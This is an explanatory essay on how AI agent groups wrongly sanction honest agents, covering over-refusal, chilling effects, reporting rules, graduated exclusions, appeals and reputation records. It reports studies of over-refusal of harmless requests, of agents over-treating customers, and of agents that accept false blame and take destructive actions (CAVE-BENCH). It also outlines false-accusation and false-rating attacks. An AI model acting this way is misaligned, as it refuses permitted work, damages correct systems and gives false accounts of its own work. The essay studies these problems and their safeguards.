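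Each training step on harmful requests adjusts the model's parameters so that it refuses them more readily. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the adjustments for different harmful requests were similar and reinforced one another. They also pointed more towards refusing harmless requests that look risky than towards answering them. A step that correctly teaches the model to refuse a harmful request can therefore raise m for a harmless one. Chen and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request overlapped more in its later layers, which may make the requests harder to tell apart.

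Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal by changing how the model learned from harmless examples that looked risky. They removed the part of each adjustment that lay along the directions shared by harmful examples, and trained the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. This reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more, in relative terms, than the next-best method, without making the model less safe.

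Even a group of agents that never punishes a harmless act could discourage harmless work. If developers train their agents on the group's correct decisions, the agents may also learn to avoid harmless work that looks like the punished acts. Kaplow's condition predicts no chilling effect in such a group.

Caution can also lead an agent to do too much. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI experts choose treatments for customers who can't judge what they need. When experts had reputations to protect, they undertreated customers less often and overcharged them less often. But experts with "efficiency-loving" preferences also provided more treatment than customers needed. A translation agent worried about complaints might similarly fill every contract with warnings and alternative wordings, which protect the agent but make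 the translation less useful.

### Agreeing with the majority and keeping quiet

Dissent also carries a risk in groups that treat unusual answers as suspicious. Suppose an agent disagrees with the majority, one of the two answers is right, and giving the right one earns it 10. A wrongful sanction again takes away 100, and dissent raises the risk of one from 1% to 8%. The agent should then give its own answer only if it is more than 85% sure, compared with more than 50% if dissent added no risk. An agent that is 80% sure would copy the majority, and the group would lose the independent judgement that makes voting useful.

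Reporting other members can be just as risky. Honest witnesses may be unable to afford a bond, and the agent that defended Charlie on Microsoft Research's platform received more downvotes than upvotes. In other systems, agents that report others risk exclusion. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups in which half the agents followed the rules and half were likely to break them. The agents competed over 15 rounds as social media marketers, chatbot services or fishing firms, and could report one another.

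Under a rule called Backfire, a small AI model checked each report, and the platform removed the reporter if the model rejected the report. Backfire was the best of five rules against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reporting system. But in the chatbot market, it did worse than random removal when the harmful agents were models that had learned bad behaviour from unrelated training data. Ye and Steinhardt point out that Backfire punishes an honest agent for an occasional mistake as harshly as it punishes a habitual liar.

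The rule that did well most consistently, EscRepVote, never removes an agent for a false report. It reduces the weight of the agent's future reports instead, using the formula

weight = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker upheld, f is the number rejected, and k sets the severity. A new agent's report has a weight of 0.67, which is just enough to trigger a check by itself.

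This is much milder than exclusion, but it can still give honest agents a reason to keep quiet. With k at 3, one rejected report lowers a new agent's weight to 0.33, and it needs six upheld reports to recover. The penalty also grows with the number of rejected reports, regardless of their share of the total. An agent that has filed 100 reports, 10 of them mistaken, has a weight of about 0.36. One that has filed 1,000 with the same accuracy has a weight of 0.06, so the platform practically ignores its reports. An honest agent that understood the rule might report only the clearest cases, even though early warnings about less certain ones could be more useful.

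Ye and Steinhardt compared which agents each rule removed and the resources its checks used, so we don't know whether honest agents also reported less to protect themselves. Researchers could test this by giving honest agents the same evidence of misconduct under Backfire and under a rule that never punishes reporters, then comparing how often they report it.

### Leaving the group

An agent or its owner can avoid all of these risks by leaving the marketplace. If the translation agent earns 10 a month there and could earn 6 elsewhere, staying is worth 4 a month. If exclusion would cost 100, its owners should leave once the monthly risk of wrongful exclusion exceeds 4%. Unlike the decision about the chemical contract, this one depends on the total risk of wrongful exclusion, including the risk of being framed in ways unrelated to the agent's work.

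Harmful agents that can easily get new identities have less reason to leave than honest agents do. If 32 of the marketplace's 95 honest agents left and all 5 harmful ones stayed, the harmful share would rise from 5% to about 7%. The operator would then need less evidence to justify excluding an agent. If it lowered its threshold for exclusion, it would wrongly exclude more honest agents, and more of the rest would leave.

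This spiral is hypothetical, since there seems to be no direct evidence of honest AI agents leaving a group because of wrongful sanctions. It would also be hard to spot in a marketplace's records, which wouldn't show whether an owner left out of fear or because business was slow.

### Accepting blame for work that was right

An accused agent that stays may also give in, even if it has done nothing wrong. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* with CAVE-BENCH, a set of 365 tasks in six domains. Each agent either took over correct work with a record of why it was correct, or did the work itself and verified it. It was then given a false claim that this work had caused a problem. The claim could come from a teammate, a planted document or the agent's own mistaken notes.

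The agent could find evidence supporting the work, but it couldn't reach the systems with the facts that would have settled the matter. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. The agent could see that someone had approved the setting and that no replacement certificate existed, but it couldn't see the certificate provider's records. It should have asked for those records and left the setting in place, because removing it would take the site's secure connection offline.

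Mao and colleagues measured the damage by replaying events that depended on the work. For the certificate, they replayed 60 secure connections, all of which had worked before the accusation. A separate AI model reviewed each agent's messages and actions and judged whether the agent had accepted blame and whether it had used the available evidence. The model agreed with human experts in 85% to 88% of the cases the experts checked.

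They tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running coding agents. The table shows seven of them. The middle column includes runs in which the agent only partly accepted blame.

| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
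| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.06% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

Models that did similar amounts of damage often did it in different ways. When Qwen-3.5-9B damaged its work, it had nearly always accepted blame without fully using the evidence. Opus 5 did much less damage overall, but in about 59% of the runs where it did some, it had already found and cited the evidence that the work was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that there was no replacement for the certificate and removed the setting anyway.

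Agents were especially likely to give in when the accusation looked like part of the job. When it was in the project's standing instructions, they accepted blame and then did damage in 39.7% of runs. Claims made with authority led to the most harm of any pressure tested. When agents had just checked the work themselves, they resisted on the basis of evidence about seven percentage points less often than when they had inherited it, though the average harm was about one point lower.

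The software around a model also affected how much damage it did. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, a similar program. MiniMax-M3 did less damage in OpenCode than in Claude Code.

Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, using four such programs. Without a safeguard, the agents damaged correct work in 42% of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent undid verified work reduced this to 13%. A gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed a second time, reduced it to 12%. The most effective safeguard blocked these actions only when the agent's recent messages looked like a false confession or a failure to use evidence. It reduced damage to 11% of runs, and the average share of replayed events that failed fell from 34% to 9%.

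CAVE-BENCH tests how agents respond to accusations, but no task varies a penalty, so the results don't show whether agents give in more often when they could lose access. Every accusation was false, so an agent that never changed anything would have done no damage. Mao and colleagues leave justified accusations to future work, which would need to test whether the gates also stop agents from fixing real mistakes.

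The results still matter for sanctions, because an agent that gives in to a false accusation can create the evidence against itself. An attacker could falsely blame the certificate setting, wait for the agent to remove that setting, and then report the outage. The log would contain a real outage, a command the agent issued, and perhaps an apology. To avoid excluding such agents, a group should check whether the problem existed before the accusation and not treat a confession alone as proof.

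### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary how often language-model agents or reinforcement-learning agents (which learn by trial and error from rewards) are wrongly sanctioned and measure what the honest ones do. Yang and colleagues came close when they calculated how CARP would perform as the share of satisfied buyers who complain rose from 5% to 20%, but they examined how much harm a perfectly calculating liar could still do, not how honest sellers would respond.

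In other studies, honest agents had no wrongful sanctions to respond to. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a system of escalating sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, but no agent triggered a sanction in any simulated run. According to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), many earlier studies of reinforcement-learning agents let them punish only agents that failed to cooperate.

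An experiment could offer honest agents both routine and suspicious-looking jobs, all harmless and each with a known value. Researchers would wrongly punish agents for 0%, 1%, 8% or 20% of the suspicious-looking jobs and record which jobs the agents accepted. They could tell some agents the rate, let others experience the punishments, and train a third group with them. A fourth version would leave the agents unchanged and let owners replace any that were punished. If agents became more cautious only in the fourth version, giving them better instructions would not solve the problem.

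### When caution is worth its cost

Some caution is useful. An agent that asks for a second confirmation before it deletes something loses a few minutes and may prevent an outage. Uncertainty about punishment might also help. In the simulated groups of *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (2025), members cooperated more when their beliefs about the expected punishment contained random errors. But those errors were in members' expectations, not in whom the group punished. *The cost of noise* (2021) describes an experiment with people in which punishment that varied randomly in strength failed to sustain cooperation.

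Defenders of a low threshold can also argue that a few lost jobs are a small price for preventing serious harm. Whether they are right depends on how many useful and harmful acts the threshold discourages and how much each is worth. In Kaplow's model, the best threshold is the one at which

(h − b_H) f_H = γ p′ b_B f_B.

The left side is the benefit of deterring slightly more harm, where h is the damage a harmful act does to others, b_H is what the act is worth to an offender who is undecided about committing it, and f_H measures how many offenders are close to undecided. The right side is the loss from deterring slightly more useful acts, and b_B and f_B are the corresponding figures for those acts. γ is the number of chances to do something useful for each chance to do harm, and p′ is how fast the false positive rate rises with the true positive rate as the group lowers its threshold.

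Suppose scores follow the bell curves used earlier, with honest scores centred on 0 and harmful ones on 2. The group examines every act, and a sanctioned agent loses 100. A harmful act is worth from 0 to 100 to the agent and does 125 of damage to others. A useful act is worth from 0 to 50. Values are spread evenly across both ranges, and there are 40 chances to do something useful for each chance to do harm. The last three columns give values per chance to do harm.

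| Threshold | Useful acts dropped | Harmful acts deterred | Gain from deterrence | Loss from chilling | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 84% | 70 | 101 | −31 |
| 1.5 | 13% | 69% | 63 | 18 | 45 |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 16% | 19 | 0 | 19 |

The best threshold is about 1.8. At a threshold of 1, the group would do better with no sanctions at all, even though it would deter most of the harm. A threshold of 3 is too strict because it saves hardly any more useful work than a threshold of 2 and deters far less harm. (Would-be offenders in this model can avoid all risk by doing nothing, so wrongful sanctions don't weaken deterrence.)

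The result depends on who benefits from useful acts. If each act is worth a further 25 to a buyer, the best threshold rises to about 2.5. The calculation also leaves out what the group gains or loses when a sanction removes an agent.

A group can't estimate the loss from chilling by counting wrongful sanctions, because honest agents that have given up risky work no longer suffer any. If 40 agents accept suspicious-looking jobs and the group wrongly punishes 8% of them, it makes about three mistakes. If it improves its accuracy and wrongly punishes only 5%, but 90 agents now accept such jobs, it makes between four and five mistakes, so the better system produces more complaints. To measure chilling, the group would have to track how many harmless jobs agents turn down, perhaps by offering some test jobs of its own.

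Kaplow also points out that a group can deter harm by examining more acts instead of accepting weaker evidence. With the same bell curves, examining half of all acts at a threshold of 1 deters harmful acts worth up to 42 and chills useful ones worth less than 8. Examining every act at a threshold of 2 takes twice as many checks, but it deters harmful acts worth up to 50 and chills only useful ones worth less than about 2.3.

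## Whether a wrongful exclusion can be undone

Honest agents would have less reason to turn down risky work, or to leave, if the group could correct its mistakes. When exclusion is permanent, even rare mistakes add up. If a group wrongly excludes 1% of its remaining honest agents each round and never readmits them, the share left after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ. About half are gone after 69 rounds, and about 37% remain after 100. With an error rate of 0.1%, about 90% would remain after 100 rounds, and with 5%, fewer than 1% would. For AI agents, 100 rounds may not take long, since a monitor that judges every agent once an hour completes 100 rounds in just over four days.

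### Shorter and graduated exclusions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she lists graduated sanctions among the features that the long-lasting ones had in common. Penalties usually started small and varied with the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

Suppose a monitor wrongly excludes an honest agent in 1% of the rounds the agent takes part in, and catches a harmful agent in half of the rounds it takes part in. The table shows the average number of rounds, out of the first 100, that each kind of agent takes part in under three rules.

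| Length of exclusion | Honest agent | Harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 63 | 2 |
| Ten rounds each time | 91 | 17 |
| One round at first, doubling each time | 98 | 14 |

Doubling the length of each successive exclusion works better than fixing it at ten rounds for both kinds of agent, because the monitor catches harmful agents so often that they soon face long exclusions. With 95 honest and 5 harmful agents, doubling allows about 3,300 more rounds of honest work than permanent exclusion, and about 60 more rounds of harmful activity. Permanent exclusion is therefore better only if a round of harmful activity does more than about 55 times as much damage as a round of honest work is worth.

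An attacker can also exploit the doubling. Seven successful false accusations would exclude an honest agent for 127 rounds in total, so a group should lengthen exclusions only for offences it has properly checked. Ostrom's communities also had an advantage that most groups of AI agents lack, because a villager who had broken the rules could hardly return under a new identity.

### Records that expire

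A group can also let old accusations lose their weight. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Each rating from 0 to 1 adds to an agent's good evidence a and its bad evidence b, and both halve every three days. The score is

c × (1 + a)/(2 + a + b) + (1 − c)/2, where c = (a + b)/(a + b + 3).

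An agent with no ratings has a confidence, c, of zero and a score of 0.5, which Cairn treats as a lack of information. Three false ratings of zero would lower a new agent's score to 0.35, but it would recover to 0.49 after nine days, the time the translation agent in the invented marketplace waited for its appeal.

Good ratings expire just as fast. If the translation agent had 20 recent perfect ratings and then lost its access, its score would fall from 0.90 to 0.63 in those nine days, without any bad reviews. By the twelfth day, c would be below 0.3, the level at which Cairn stops recommending an agent. Expiry therefore leaves a wronged agent with a neutral record, and the agent has to earn its good ratings again.

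An excluded agent can earn back a good score only if somebody uses it. In simulations, Chard and colleagues compared ways of choosing which agent to call. When agents chose at random, the scores identified liars perfectly. When agents called only peers above a minimum score, detection fell from 1.00 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect, because low-scoring agents got no more work and so no more ratings. Chard and colleagues were looking for liars, but an honest agent below the minimum would be stuck in the same way. A marketplace could send low-scoring agents a few small jobs to find out whether they are honest.

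Letting records expire also brings harmful agents back. In the simulations, some agents answered correctly at first and then turned bad. Once others noticed, these agents got little work. Their records then faded, other agents tried them again, and their scores fell again. Expiry may be acceptable if it leads to a few failed calls to a data service, but probably not if it leads to a few more frauds.

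### Fast appeals and accurate appeals

Unlike expiry, an appeal can distinguish honest agents from harmful ones. If appeals eventually reversed 80% of wrongful exclusions, the rate of lasting mistakes would fall from 1% to 0.2% a round, and about 82% of honest agents would avoid permanent exclusion over 100 rounds instead of 37%. The 82% figure depends only on how accurate appeals are, but slower appeals would mean larger losses for wrongly excluded agents while they wait.

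Suppose the translation agent earns 1 unit an hour. If it has to wait nine days for a perfectly accurate appeal, it loses 216 units. If a one-hour review first clears 80% of honest agents and the rest wait for the nine-day appeal, it loses about 44 units on average. The quick review will also readmit some harmful agents, so perhaps it should restore access only to small jobs until the slower appeal is over.

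Even an hour's exclusion may be too long. If a client takes bids for a large contract between two and three in the afternoon, a competitor needs the translation agent gone only for that hour, and still benefits if the marketplace restores the agent's keys at three. No appeal that starts after the exclusion can prevent this attack. To prevent it, the marketplace would have to let the agent bid while it checks the report, and hold back the contract's files and payment until it has finished. This is safe if the harm comes from doing the job, but not if the agent can do damage merely by being connected.

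Who hears the appeal also matters, since anyone who has captured the judges can reject every appeal quickly.

### How much to forgive

A group that can't tell mistakes from misconduct can still forgive some apparent offences. Game theorists have studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

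Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates against that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the cycle. During the cycle, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

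Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that a more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, can do better. It always cooperates after cooperation, but it also cooperates after a defection with some probability q. The best q is the largest one that doesn't make cheating worthwhile. A player who defects once against it gains 5 − 3 = 2. In the next round, the partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the cheat, who has gone back to cooperating, gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating once therefore doesn't pay as long as

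2 ≤ 3(1 − q), or q ≤ 1/3.

A player who always defects averages 5q + (1 − q), where q is the forgiveness rate. This is no more than 3 if q is at most one half. The first limit is stricter, so the forgiveness rate is one third. An accidental defection between two players who forgive at this rate leads to two retaliations on average before they cooperate again.

The limit of one third depends on these payoffs and on players caring about later rounds as much as the present one. If the payoff for cheating were 5.5 instead of 5, the limit would be one sixth.

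People forgive in similar games. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the main treatments, the computer switched each player's intended move one time in eight. Players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where the payoffs allowed cooperation to last, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players didn't retaliate after a first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after punishing their partner.

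A marketplace can't simply copy the one third by ignoring a third of its exclusions at random, because it would spare guilty agents as often as honest ones. In the single-round illustration, the misconduct that threshold 1 deters would fall from 68 to about 45. An appeal that was at all able to tell honest agents from guilty ones would do better. The defections in the experiment were also accidents, whereas an attacker who knows that the marketplace overlooks a first report will file two. And if an owner can register a new agent for a few cents, they can use a new one for each offence, so the marketplace would treat every offence as a first.

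### Cheap identities and lasting ones

If new identities are easy to create, a framed agent can quickly return under another name, but so can a harmful one, and other members can't tell which of the two a newcomer is. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the consequences in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, many players meet at random, sometimes make mistakes, and can change their names. Cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers badly for a while, so that players lose something by starting again. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists the same problem among the threats to an open network of researchers and describes newcomers as having to "pay their dues".

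These dues must be at least as large as what an owner can gain by cheating and then switching names. If the gain is 40, the switch must cost at least 40, in fees or in lost income while nobody trusts the new agent. An honest agent that returns after a wrongful exclusion pays the same amount, and so does every honest newcomer.

Lasting identities avoid that problem. Friedman and Resnick suggested giving each person one free pseudonym that can't be replaced. For AI agents, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes combining a cryptographic identity, fingerprints of the agent's algorithm and behaviour, and a record of who is liable for it. That would make it harder for an owner to swap the model behind a trusted name or run many clones. But an agent framed under such an identity can't leave the false record behind. A behavioural fingerprint might also link the record to an honest copy that the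 owner registers later.

### A model of agents that can start again

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when reputation is enough to keep an agent honest if it can start again after stealing. Each agent has a reputation score and a measure of how much evidence supports that score, and customers entrust more business to agents that are high on both. In each round, the agent either works honestly, choosing how much effort to make and earning a fee on that business, or steals a fixed share of the business, pays any re-entry cost and continues with a worse record.

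A good reputation therefore gives an agent more to lose and also more to steal. When reputations change very slowly and agents post no deposit, temptation grows with reputation if

θ > f/(1 − β),

where θ is the share it can steal, f is the fee, and β is how much a payment next round is worth compared with the same payment now. The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee forever. Gatta and colleagues mostly use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. With β at 0.9, future fees are worth 0.6 per unit of business, which is less than the 0.7 an agent can steal, so the most trusted agents are the most tempted. With β at 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2, and a better reputation makes an agent more reliable.

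They also compared two consequences of theft. In one, the agent has to start again with almost no reputation. In the other, it keeps its identity and its long history, with a lower score. Theft was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent had to start again, because it lost more. But starting again deters theft only because a new identity is nearly worthless at first, which amounts to putting every newcomer at a disadvantage until it builds a reputation. The result therefore doesn't mean that making new identities easy to get improves behaviour.

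Deposits that a thief forfeits also generally made theft less attractive. But larger deposits led honest agents to put in less effort, because tying up money made extra business less profitable.

The model leaves out wrongful exclusion. In it, customers' feedback depends only on the quality of the work, so an honest agent never gets an undeserved bad record. If records could be false, a harsh restart would harm some honest agents, which the model doesn't count, and it would deter less.

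### What a restored agent gets back

If the translation agent wins its appeal, the marketplace can restore its access in seconds by issuing new keys. Its rating is harder to repair, especially on an ERC-8004 registry, where only the client who posted a false rating can withdraw it. Xiong and colleagues note that the registry marks a withdrawn rating as revoked but never deletes it. Ethereum's draft specification presents this permanence as an advantage because it preserves the audit trail. The agent can post a response, but responses don't change the registry's average.

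One false rating can be very hard to outweigh. The deployed registry accepts almost any number as a score. Its most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to zero. The agent would then need about 14,000 ratings of 100 to get back to an average of 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting scores to a fixed range and using a median or trimmed mean, which would undo most such damage without anybody's permission.

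A rating can still count against an agent after the accuser withdraws it. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a website that scores registered agents, removes revoked ratings from an agent's feedback score but counts them in its "reliability" score, on the grounds that many revocations suggest an unreliable agent. An attacker could apparently harm a competitor by posting false ratings and then withdrawing them.

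Records on different blockchains are separate, so neither an agent's false ratings nor its good ones carry over from one to another. The forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* gives the example of an agent with three identities and three scores on three blockchains, and no proof on any of them that the identities belong to the same agent.

The agent's memory may also need repair. If the marketplace hosted the agent and deleted its files during the exclusion, the agent will return without its customers' glossaries and preferences. If the agent accepted blame for something it didn't do, as many did in the CAVE-BENCH tests, it may have saved a note that it was at fault, and it could keep "correcting" good work after it returns. The owner should check for such notes before the agent takes new jobs.

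The last thing to restore is what other agents remember. Forty-two agents commented on the false accusation against Charlie on Microsoft Research's platform, and deleting the thread would not change anything they had saved about it elsewhere. Expiring scores don't fully solve this, because an agent that saved a Cairn score sees the old number until it requests the score again, and the written reasons behind old ratings stay in Cairn's log, where other agents can search for them. A marketplace could keep a list of the agents that received an accusation and send each of them the correction. The correction would miss agents that heard the accusation second-hand, and there seems to be no published test of whether AI agents that receive such a correction resume dealing with the accused agent.
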